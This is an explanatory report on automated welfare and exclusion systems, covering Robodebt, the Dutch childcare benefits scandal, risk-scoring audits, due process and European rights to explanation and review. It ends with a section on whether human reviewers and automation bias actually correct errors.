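Government staff who checked benefit payments reported problems in early 2016, in person and in writing. Some told the media about debts the government was imposing without proof. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare organization, asked the government to suspend the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman and two Senate inquiries then investigated, but the scheme continued until 2020.

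Some recipients did get a decision from a body outside the department, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard a series of cases that questioned whether Robodebt was lawful. These rulings should have been a serious warning, because the objection applied to the method and not just to one person's payslips. But each case concerned one person's debt, and the government kept using the method against everyone else.

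Moynihan attributes the delay partly to how the government measured success. It tracked gross savings rather than accuracy, so a false debt that someone paid counted the same as a real one. Senior officials knew how much ministers wanted those savings. Raising doubts threatened the savings target, and many officials set their concerns aside.

The tribunal had not stopped the scheme, but a federal court ruled the policy unlawful in 2019, and the government ended it the next year. Nearly 381,000 people received compensation or had their debts reduced to zero. That is more than seven times the number of people in Michigan's review, though some of the people in Australia may have owed some money under a proper calculation.

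A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later noted that many former benefit recipients were likely to be vulnerable because of illness, homelessness, domestic violence or money problems, and called the provisions to support them "hopelessly inadequate". Such people would also find it especially hard to keep old payslips, get online or argue with a debt collector. Some took out loans or sold their cars to pay, and at least two suicides were associated with the scheme.

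## What happens when a risk score picks benefit claimants for investigation?

A risk score only ranks claimants, unlike the systems in Michigan and Australia, which turned a mismatch in the records directly into a debt. Officials decide what to do about the people at the top of the ranking. They may ask for documents, hold back a payment, visit the person's home or do nothing. In the Netherlands, thousands of families ended up with debts they couldn't pay even though humans made the final decisions, which is the safeguard agencies cite when they defend their models.

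### What a ranking does to people

An agency usually investigates as many claimants as its staff can handle. Suppose a city has 30,000 claimants and enough investigators for 1,000 cases a year, so it investigates the 1,000 claimants with the highest scores. If fraud halves the next year, the city will still investigate 1,000 people, and more of them will be innocent.

An investigation can hurt claimants before anyone has found them guilty. They may wait weeks for money they need for rent, or spend days looking for old invoices. If they miss a letter, an official may stop the benefit because the file is incomplete.

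### How past investigations steer new ones

A model learns from earlier investigations, so its scores also reflect whom officials used to suspect. Suppose two neighborhoods have 10,000 claims each, and 5% of the claims in each contain an error. Officials distrust the first neighborhood, so they check 1,000 claims there and only 100 in the second. They find 50 errors in the first and 5 in the second. If the developers treat every unchecked claim as correct, the model will estimate that errors are ten times as common in the first neighborhood. Investigators who follow the scores will then return there, and the errors they find will seem to confirm the scores.

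Training the model only on checked claims solves this problem, since the error rate among those is 5% in both places. It doesn't help if officials are also stricter in the first neighborhood and count a missing signature as an error only there. Checking a random sample of claims by the same standard everywhere would deal with both problems.

After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the Dutch tax authority investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). A University of Antwerp summary argues that such targeting shaped the historical data and led the Dutch risk model to rate foreigners as more likely to cheat. That is plausible, but the government says it can't reconstruct the model's selections, so nobody can measure the size of the effect.

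### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and works out the final amount later. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated it. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits agency, then part of the tax authority, ran a risk model every month before paying childcare and rent benefits.

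1. Training. Developers compared past applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect.
2. Scoring. The model gave each new application, or change to an existing one, points for several dozen risk factors.
3. Selection. The applications with the highest scores went to staff, while the agency automatically approved those with low scores.
4. Delay. The agency held back money while staff looked at the case.
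5. Decision. An official could ask for documents and then approve, change or stop the benefit.

Sources disagree about the fourth step, the suspension of payments. Amnesty International reports that selection immediately led to suspended payments. According to Dienst Toeslagen's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the agency delayed payment only on new applications, and parents who had reported a change kept receiving the old amount until staff had finished their review. Even then, a mother who needed two more days of childcare for a new job would have had to pay for them herself in the meantime.

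One of the risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The finance ministry told parliament in a letter that a lack of citizenship could never get someone selected on its own (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022). This is probably true of a score with dozens of factors, but if two parents are alike in every other way and the cut-off falls between their scores, nationality determines which of them officials investigate. The data protection authority tested the model with pairs of invented profiles that differed only in nationality, and the non-Dutch profile got the higher risk score, according to the University of Antwerp.

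The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million, as Computable reported, partly because the tax authority had also kept data on second nationalities that it should have deleted in January 2014.

Removing the citizenship question would not have eliminated nationality's influence on the risk score, because the model also used how long a person had held a Dutch citizen service number, which the agency's own documentation described as a way to tell how long someone had been in the country. Single people and people with low incomes were also overrepresented. The childcare claimants whom staff checked had reported an average income of about €15,000, compared with about €38,500 for all recipients.

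### Missing papers and full repayment

The officials who handled these cases could see that the model had given an application a high score, but not why, so they couldn't tell parents which detail had looked doubtful. Amnesty International found that parents who asked what was wrong, or which document was missing, often got no answer. A parent in that position has to prove everything about a year of childcare without knowing which document matters.

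Dienst Toeslagen examined 600 childcare cases that the model had selected. Staff had sent a letter asking for information in 448 of them, and in 221 of those they received no reply or an incomplete one. They sent a reminder in only 71 of the 221. In 600 comparison cases, which the agency had picked because the benefits were large, staff sent reminders even less often, in 14 of the 197 cases with a missing or incomplete reply.

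The mistakes were so expensive because the tax authority could reclaim the whole benefit if a parent had failed to pay a small part of her own contribution, or if a signature was missing from the childcare contract. If a year of childcare cost €15,000, a parent with a low income could get up to €14,400 (96%) from the state, while one with a high income would get about €5,000 (a third). If both had to repay everything because of a missing signature, the poorer parent would owe almost three times as much.

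The University of Antwerp puts the average demand at €27,500 to €30,000. Parents had to pay at once unless the tax authority let them pay in installments, which it could not do if it thought they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. According to Amnesty International, it assumed this by default when a parent labeled a fraudster owed more than €3,000. At the average demand, almost any family would have been over that limit. The tax authority was therefore treating the size of the debt as evidence of bad intent, although the repayment rule had made the debt so large.

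### Was it the model, the law or the officials?

Most of the victims probably got into trouble through something other than the risk model, though many accounts describe the affair as a scandal about an algorithm. The model picked about 26,000 childcare applications in just under seven years, or roughly 4,000 a year. Under a fixed rule much like Michigan's, the agency also sent a mass mailing that asked parents for information whenever a childcare provider's annual statement was missing or differed significantly from the application. It sent about 193,000 of these letters a year between 2007 and 2018, according to Palmen (2026), the state secretary in charge of compensating the parents. About 87% of the recipients responded, which leaves some 25,000 a year who didn't.

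Dienst Toeslagen also compared the more than 80,000 people the model had selected, for either childcare or rent benefit, with the list of recognized victims, and found about 5,500 of them on it. DutchNews reported that the government had recognized 33,335 victims by January 2024, so the model had at some point selected roughly one in six victims. Even for those people, the selection may not have caused their problems.

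The same study concluded that staff treated people selected by the model no more harshly than people selected in other ways. This is some evidence that the model wasn't the cause of the harsh treatment, but not that the agency treated people fairly, since the other checks were harsh too. The agency's own employees reviewed the files, using a method checked by two outside professors, and deliberately did not judge whether any decision was right.

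The law was strict from the start. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) describes how parliament left out a hardship clause, which would have let officials make exceptions, although the Council of State had warned that leaving it out could lead to grave injustices. After a Bulgarian gang was found in 2013 to have defrauded the benefits system, both chambers of parliament unanimously passed tougher rules. The Council of State, which is also the highest administrative court, made things worse by overruling lower courts for years when they read the law more leniently. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the tax authority could take back part of a benefit instead of all of it.

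Officials can't be blamed much for following the highest court, but no law forced them to skip reminders or to leave out which document was missing when they wrote to parents. They were also under pressure to collect because, according to Amnesty International, the tax authority's fraud detection had to bring in enough money to cover its costs.

The repayment rule and the way officials enforced it probably caused most of the financial damage. Even without the model, the mass mailing and the group investigations would have led to ruinous demands. Parents picked by the model would usually have faced a delay and a modest correction if the agency had reclaimed only the amount in dispute. The model was still discriminatory, and a fair hearing for every parent it selected would not have changed that.

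The agency also used the scores on more people than the government first admitted. In December 2021 the government told parliament that the agency had not used the model in its group fraud investigations. Four months later, the Ministerie van Financiën wrote that staff had added the scores to files for those investigations and for others, including work on terrorist financing. The accounting firm PwC found in 2023 that this wider use had not directly led the agency to cut or stop anyone's benefits.

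### How many parents were victims

| Number of parents | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 26,000 | An estimate of those wrongly treated as deliberate frauds between 2012 and 2018, given by Bouwmeester |
| 35,000 | An estimate of those ordered to repay everything, given by the University of Antwerp |
| 33,335 | Those the government had recognized as victims by January 2024 |
| 43,753 | Those it had recognized by the end of 2025, out of 69,577 who applied |

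The first figure matches the number of childcare applications the model selected only by coincidence. The last figure comes from the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), which gives the average award as about €40,400.

The official count of victims is disputed. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) describes a June 2026 report in the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims. These parents had said that the tax authority stopped their benefit without writing to them first. The compensation office believed them because it thought the old mailing records were incomplete. Government auditors have since found records of such letters and considered them accurate.

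Palmen rejects the figure of 20,000. She argues that the records show that a standard letter went out but not everything that happened afterwards, and that a parent could also qualify for other reasons. Her letter to parliament, published by the Ministerie van Financiën (2026), lists five signs of bias that assessors looked for, such as asking a parent for far too many documents. The true number will probably never be known, because the government would have to assess every parent again to find out who was wrongly compensated, and it has promised not to do that.

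The compensation office also made the opposite mistake, rejecting parents who were victims. It turned down 14,805 parents in a quick first check and then recognized them as victims in a full assessment, according to answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. The full assessment used more records and let parents tell their story. Another 92 parents succeeded only after a formal objection.

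### The ruling against SyRI

Another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), combined data from several government bodies to look for possible fraud, mainly in poor neighborhoods. Residents did not know that they were being screened or what might make them look suspicious. On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model secret, so neither the court nor the residents could check how it worked.

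The benefits agency used its own model to select the parents in the childcare affair, although *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal* (Blokker, 2026) attributes the selection to SyRI. The court did not forbid risk scoring in general, and Dutch cities continued to use it.

### Audits in five countries

Rotterdam used a model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients a year until 2021. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data, which covered 12,707 past investigations, and published their analysis in 2023. They changed one characteristic at a time and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. Some of the 315 inputs were caseworkers' subjective impressions, so the data could include the caseworkers' prejudices.

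The French family benefit agency, CNAF, gives millions of households a risk score every month. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the code of older versions, in which low income, unemployment and living in a poor area all raised the score. The agency says it is looking for payment errors, and people whose income changes often have to file more declarations and so make more mistakes. But this means the agency sends inspectors to people largely because their lives are unstable. In October 2024 fifteen organizations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the system.

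In Sweden, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet studied checks on parents who claimed benefits for staying home with a sick child. They reported in 2024 that the social insurance agency's model wrongly picked women, people with a foreign background and people on low incomes for investigation more often than others. This is stronger evidence than a list of risk factors, because the reporters could see how the investigations ended.

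Much less is known about the results in Denmark. Amnesty International reported in 2024 that the Danish benefits authority used up to 60 models, one of which looked for people with ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. The authority did not give Amnesty the data needed to measure errors, so Amnesty's criticism is mainly about the models' design.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions checked one of its models, which flags requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In the analysis, released in 2024 after a freedom of information request, the department found differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in who was selected. It said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment because staff made the final decisions.

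The Guardian reported in 2024 that about two-thirds of the British housing benefit claims an automated system had marked as high risk over three years were legitimate, and that officials had needlessly investigated more than 200,000 people as a result. About one flag in three was correct, close to the 31% in the worked example at the start.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. The city left out nationality and gender, used only 15 characteristics, chose a model type whose scores staff could explain, and consulted outside experts and welfare recipients. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw published a detailed account of the project in June 2025.

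The first version, trained on about 3,400 earlier investigations, wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers then changed how much weight each past case had in the training data, and the difference almost disappeared in tests on past cases.

In 2023 the city tried the model on around 1,600 new applications. The bias returned, but this time the model more often wrongly flagged women and people with Dutch nationality. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding those who needed investigating. The city dropped the model that November.

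The correction had worked for past applicants, but new ones were different enough to undo it. Amsterdam discovered this by testing the model on live applications and comparing it with its own staff. Welfare recipients on the city's advisory council had opposed the project from early on. They doubted there was enough fraud to justify it, and a fairer score would not have answered that objection.

### Removals from food and pension rolls in India

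Officials in two Indian states went beyond investigating people and took benefits away based on their systems' results. These systems mostly matched records and did not rank people by risk.

Telangana combined government databases to find households that seemed too well off for subsidized food. Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that the state had canceled more than 1.8 million food cards between 2014 and 2019, many of them without notice. Bismillah Bee's family lost its card because the system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. After India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the canceled cards in person, officials found that about 7.5% of the first 200,000 or so requests for review were valid. That figure doesn't count people who had died, moved away or never heard about the review.

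In Haryana, a family database wrongly listed living pensioners as dead. Dhuli Chand, who was 102, rode through the streets in a mock wedding procession in 2022 to show that he was alive. The state had stopped the old-age pensions of some 63,000 people because of the database, and it later acknowledged that about 44,000 of them were entitled to their pensions.

A field visit before the cut-off would have caught most of these mistakes. Officials made the visits, but only after the payments had stopped.

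### Does it help that a human decides?

In the Dutch case, humans made the decisions. The University of Antwerp writes that the tax authority stopped payments without any official assessing the case, but both the ministry and the benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, say that staff handled every selected application. Staff also didn't simply follow the score. Dienst Toeslagen found that they reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases, so in the rest they left it unchanged or raised it.

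The same 60% to 70% is weak evidence that the model was good at finding errors, though an agency could present it as proof. An official could stop a benefit after receiving no answer or finding a trivial mistake, and either case would count as a success for the model.

The final decision also comes too late to correct an unfair selection. Suppose one in three families in every group has a small mistake in its papers. If officials check 30% of non-Dutch families and 3% of Dutch ones, 10% of non-Dutch families will lose money, but only 1% of Dutch ones. Every official may have applied the rules correctly, and nobody looking at a single file would notice the unfair selection.

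Few people got a second decision. Nearly 93,000 selected applications led to about 3,700 formal objections and 334 court appeals. Before October 2019, judges hearing a parent's appeal would have been bound by the same strict reading of the law as the official who had stopped her benefit.

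## What rights to notice, reasons and review does the law give?

Dutch parents could challenge the benefits agency only after it had decided against them. Since 1970, Americans on welfare have had a constitutional right to a hearing before their payments stop, but that right binds only the government. European data law also covers banks and platforms, though its main protection applies only when software makes the decision alone.

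### A hearing before the payments stop

In the late 1960s, a New York City caseworker who doubted that a welfare recipient still qualified had to discuss it with the recipient. If the doubts remained and a supervisor shared them, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official for a review, with a written statement if he wished. If that official agreed with the caseworker, the payments stopped at once. The recipient could get a full hearing only after that, and officials admitted that these hearings missed the official time limits.

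In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must get a hearing before their benefits are cut off. The Court reasoned that recipients have nothing else to live on, so a mistaken cut-off leaves them desperate immediately, and looking for food and rent money makes it harder to fight the welfare office. Recipients must get timely notice with detailed reasons, and be able to speak in person, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official must then decide based only on the evidence from the hearing and explain the decision.

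The justices required a spoken hearing partly because many recipients could not write well enough to defend themselves on paper. An online multiple-choice questionnaire, like the one Michigan used, has the same weakness as a written defense.

### Weighing the cost of a mistake

Six years later, the Court made clear that most people get less than this. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 when a state agency decided, from medical reports and a questionnaire, that he had recovered. He wanted a hearing before the payments ended. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) refused him one and set out what judges must weigh:

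1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Disability benefits don't depend on being poor, so the majority thought a disabled worker could more often fall back on savings or other aid. Doctors' reports are also easier to judge on paper than disputes about who is telling the truth. The agency had already sent Eldridge its reasons and offered him a chance to reply, and any representative he chose could have read the whole file. The dissent pointed out that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and that his family had to sleep in one bed, but the majority judged procedures by how they work in most cases, not in rare exceptions.

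The two sides also disagreed about how often denials were overturned. Eldridge's supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6%, which covered only people who had lost a first reconsideration and appealed again. The government cited a rate of 3.3% for all benefit denials, but this left out mistakes the agency had corrected at reconsideration. Including them raised the rate to 12.2%. The Court considered the figures relevant but not decisive, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal didn't prove that the first decision had been careless.

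### The test applied to one automated suspension

Suppose a state's software stops a mother's food benefits, worth $300 a month, because a hiring database shows she has a new job. The job belongs to someone with a similar name. She can appeal, but that takes two months. She argues that the state should have sent her a letter naming the employer and given her two weeks to answer before it stopped the money.

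Her interest is strong because she needs the benefit to buy food. To judge the risk of a mistake, a court would want to know how often the software is wrong. Suppose it stops 1,000 people's benefits a month and 690 of them have no new job, about the same share as in the worked example at the start. If 400 of those 690 answer the letter and clear themselves, each avoids going without $600 in benefits over two months.

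The state would pay two extra weeks of benefits, totaling $140 per person, to the 310 people who do have jobs, or about $43,000 in all. If handling each of 500 replies costs another $30, the total is about $58,000, or $146 for each family spared. A court could easily find that worthwhile.

If the software is instead right 98% of the time, only 20 of the 1,000 people are innocent, and the letter might help 12 of them. The extra payments to the other 980 would cost about $137,000, more than $11,000 for each family spared. The mother could still rely on *Goldberg*, because her benefit depends on need. Someone whose benefit doesn't depend on need might get only an appeal afterwards.

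The example shows that the software's precision can determine how much process people are due, although judges don't do this kind of arithmetic and families' hunger is hard to compare with the state's expenses. Few agencies know how precise their software is. In *Mathews* the Court also gave "substantial weight" to officials' good-faith belief that their procedures were fair, which is hard to justify if the officials have never tested the software.

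### Why the Constitution rarely reaches platforms and vendors

The Constitution protects people from the government, so someone banned by Facebook or listed by Spamhaus can't demand a *Goldberg* hearing. In 2022, a federal judge dismissed Donald Trump's lawsuit over the closing of his Twitter account, rejecting his free-speech claim for the same reason.

Private companies count as "state actors" only in special circumstances, such as when the government is deeply involved in their conduct. In its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan applied this exception to two companies that had worked on Michigan's MiDAS system. Employees of CSG, a consulting company, sat with state employees, used state email addresses and led joint teams. Fast Enterprises supplied the software. State officials supervised its work,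 and it may have helped write the defective forms. The court noted that depending on public contracts does not by itself make a company a state actor.

No higher court reviewed this ruling. The two companies settled with the remaining plaintiffs for $180,000, according to Gilman, who sees a perverse incentive in the law because a vendor is less likely to count as a state actor if the state buys a finished product and never examines how it works, even though this is more dangerous for claimants.

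A vendor can also be held responsible if it does something that only governments traditionally do. In 2023 a federal court in California held that Bank of America could be a state actor for this reason. The bank paid out the state's unemployment benefits and had frozen some claimants' accounts. This reasoning may not cover a vendor that only scores claims, because charities have always decided whom to help too.

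People can also lose rights that ordinary laws would give them when an agency relies on a vendor. LexisNexis maintained that its property searches did not have to meet the accuracy standards of American credit-reporting law. Gilman reports that the Social Security Administration then used this position to deny claimants a chance to contest the results.

### Why the Michigan officials were immune

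The people accused through MiDAS had also sued state officials, who plainly did act for the government. But American officials have "qualified immunity", which means they owe damages only if they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established.

In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, let the case go ahead on the plaintiffs' claim that the state had cut off benefits with no notice or hearing, which *Goldberg* clearly forbids. Evidence then showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when they were accused, and lost money only later. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023), two of the three Sixth Circuit judges therefore ruled that *Goldberg* did not settle the matter and that the officials had no warning from any other case that their forms were inadequate.

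The majority thought it made no sense to let software like MiDAS make findings about a person's intent, and it criticized the averaging of wages and the size of the penalties. It also said it would have ruled the same way if staff had made every decision.

Judge Batchelder dissented. In her view, the state deprived people of property when it declared them guilty and imposed the penalties, not when it later took the money. She thought notice and a hearing should have come before the finding, and that a jury should have decided whether the two officials were to blame. Her view fits what happened better, because people who missed the accusation usually missed the deadline for contesting it too.

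Because the majority left open whether the forms were constitutional, the next agency to use similar ones can argue that the law is still unclear. Immunity only protects officials from paying damages personally, so a court could still order an agency to change its forms. In *Bauserman*, the other big MiDAS case, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people to seek damages from the state itself under Michigan's constitution, but they waited almost a decade for compensation.

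### What European law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies and most public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a specific law authorizes, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

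Losing an account you earn your living with is probably serious enough for the legal rules on automated decisions to apply, but losing a Facebook page with a few holiday photos may not be. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had made automated decisions when it shut drivers out of its app over alleged fraud, because its staff's involvement was little more than symbolic.

An organization can avoid Article 22 by having a person genuinely make the decision. Article 22 also protects only individuals, so a company whose mail server is on a blocklist can't use it. Separate rules apply to the police, and EU law leaves national security to the member states.

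### When the score is the decision

One organization often calculates a score and another acts on it, which can leave nobody responsible for the decision. In one German case, a lender refused an applicant a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed the score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the details secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

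In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

The ruling could matter for other lists and scores that one organization shares with many others. If European car dealers turned away everyone with a watchlist alert, the company that generated the alerts might be responsible for the refusals. It's less clear that the ruling would have helped the Dutch parents. Officials often left the benefit unchanged, so the risk score didn't determine the outcome. But it did determine whose payments the agency held back, and a parent could argue that losing access to the money was serious enough on its own.

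### What an explanation must contain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't be trusted to pay. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, it claimed trade secrecy.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to learn which of her data the company had used and how, in a form she could understand. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough.

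A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or data regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally let companies refuse to answer a customer if doing so would endanger a business secret. The Court held that national law may not settle such disputes in advance.

The procedure is still slow for someone who has lost an income. A company normally has a month to answer a request and can take two more if the request is complex. A dispute over secrecy adds to the delay.

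### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover, because it applies even when a person makes the final decision. Anyone seriously affected can ask the organization that used a "high-risk" AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 doesn't entitle them to a new decision.

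The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so a risk score like the Dutch one would probably count. The list also includes credit scoring, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. It does not include spam filtering or platform moderation. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so systems like Michigan's and Australia's, which did some of the worst damage, would probably not be covered.

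The 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the duties for these high-risk uses to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also requires organizations to tell people when such a system makes or helps make a decision about them. Digital Policy Alert (2026) notes that the May agreement on the amendment also set fixed dates for this duty.

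The start date for Article 86 is less certain. A claimant could argue that it has applied since August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which appears to be among the postponed parts, so an agency would probably refuse to answer a request under Article 86 before December 2027.

### Changes to Article 22 in Brussels and London

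In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

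The member states seemed to share some of these doubts. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text from the Council, which represents their governments, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and now has to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 applies until they agree on a new law.

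Britain has already relaxed its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organizations use software alone to make serious decisions in many more situations, without needing consent, a contract or a specific law. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. People must still be able to learn about the decision, respond to it and get a human to intervene. But these protections mostly help after the decision, and only if the person uses them. That may be tolerable when a company refuses someone a phone contract, but it is riskier when a bank freezes their account or an agency stops their benefits.

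### Would reasons help people cheat?

Operators give two arguments for keeping their systems secret. One is that competitors could copy them. This is a weak reason for a public agency to withhold an explanation, and sometimes there is little to protect. Gilman describes two researchers who sent 42 requests for records on predictive algorithms to 23 American states. Most governments didn't respond, and those that did often had no records of how the systems came about. Washington, D.C.'s human services department had no documents on the accuracy of the fraud detection system it had bought. Agencies could avoid some of these problems by requiring vendors to waive trade secrecy in the contract.

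The other argument, that giving reasons helps people avoid detection, is much stronger. It applies best when cheats can try many times and easily change whatever gave them away. A spammer who loses 1,000 fake accounts and gets a detailed explanation for each can compare them and work out the rule, while an innocent user gets only one explanation and has little use for the rule.

But to defend herself, the mother in the food benefits example needs to know which employer reported her, not how the software matches names. Naming the employer wouldn't help a recipient who is hiding a job, because he already knows where he works. Reasons limited to the facts of the case would have helped many of the people Michigan accused and revealed almost nothing useful to fraudsters.

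The Austrian kind of explanation can be more dangerous in fraud cases. Nobody can easily fake two years at an address, but a scammer who learns that a different phone number would have cleared him can buy one. The operator could instead show the details to a court, a regulator or, as a judge suggested for the No Fly List, a lawyer with clearance. The user still needs to hear roughly what the accusation is, because a reviewer can check whether the evidence supports it but may not know, for example, that a phone belonged to the user's brother.

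An operator can also act first and explain later. This suits a suspected account hijacking, but a spammer can still use the explanation to avoid detection next time, and an innocent person doesn't know the reason until then. For someone who lives on welfare payments, a delayed explanation is acceptable only if the payments continue until it arrives.

### Which rights reach which system

Whether someone has a right to an explanation depends more on who runs the system than on how much harm it does.

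| Exclusion system | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Private email blocklist | No constitutional right | GDPR rights only if the entry concerns an identifiable person |
| Platform account ban | No constitutional right | Reasons and a complaint under the Digital Services Act, and Article 22 if software decided alone |
| No-fly list | Notice, and a summary of reasons where possible, for citizens and permanent residents | Mostly national law and separate rules for police data |
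| Credit score or alert | A right to dispute errors under credit-reporting law | Article 22 and an explanation if others draw strongly on it |
| Benefit stopped by a fixed rule | A hearing first if the benefit depends on need, otherwise the *Mathews* test | Article 22 if software decided alone, but probably not the AI Act |
| Benefit stopped after a risk score | The same | Article 22 if the score was decisive, and probably Article 86 from December 2027 |

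## Does review by a human, or by a second AI system, correct the errors?

European law treats a human decision as a safeguard, and platforms respond to complaints about wrongful bans by promising another review. These reviews can correct mistakes if the reviewer gets information that the first decision lacked and is free to act on it. Many human reviewers have neither the information nor the freedom, and a second AI system that works from the same data as the first can repeat its errors.

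### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a hacker takes over a florist's Facebook page and posts a scam, and Facebook bans her. A reviewer who rechecks only the post will uphold the ban, as in the hijacking cases described earlier. To clear her, the reviewer would also need the login records and her explanation that she lost her phone that morning.

The reviewer also needs time. Reading the post takes ten seconds, but comparing the login history with the account holder's explanation might take ten minutes. A reviewer who must close 300 cases in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each.

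A reviewer who concludes that a ban was wrong needs the authority to lift it, and the system must then restore the account. At Discord, a bug kept accounts banned after staff had cleared them. Reviewers must also be able to disagree with the software without hurting their careers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) links this condition to targets for the number of cases closed. Reversing a decision often takes longer than approving it, so such targets penalize reviewers who look carefully.

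The same work recommends training reviewers on cases that the system got wrong. An operator could also use such cases to test reviewers. If it adds 100 bans it knows to be wrong to the queue without telling the reviewers, and they reverse 30, their review catches roughly 30% of mistakes of that kind. The ordinary rejection rate doesn't measure this, because a reviewer who rejects every appeal has the same rate as one who happens to get only guilty users and correctly rejects their appeals.

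*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticizes the usual focus on the person who operates the AI, and instead examines whether the person subject to the decision has the opportunity to understand and question it. The florist's case supports this change of focus, because even a careful reviewer won't learn about the lost phone unless she can tell him.

### Automation bias

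Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A benefits officer may overlook a false claim because the software didn't flag it, or stop an honest claimant's payments because the software flagged them, even though the payslips in the file are in order.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted only decisions made entirely by software, and others relied on officials to use their own judgment. The strictest required "meaningful" oversight but didn't define it. Green concluded that most research suggests people can't reliably do what any of these policies require.

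The studies he reviewed show that people sometimes follow algorithms blindly and sometimes reject good advice. When they depart from an algorithm's recommendation, they are usually wrong. London police officers judged the matches from a live face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and kept them in jail.

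But some of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing tasks quickly, and asked them to judge things such as whether a stranger would commit another crime. All four studies that did not show the bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Some experts doing their real work did show the bias, but the evidence for this was much weaker.

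That is encouraging for review by trained staff, but experts can still be misled. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, dermatologists became less accurate when researchers showed them a wrong AI answer. A moderator with 96 seconds per case may also behave more like a hurried online worker than a doctor with a patient.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when they had a favorable view of AI, or when a correction took extra work. An appeals system also discourages corrections if upholding a ban takes one click but lifting it requires a written justification. Requiring a short justification for both decisions would remove that difference.

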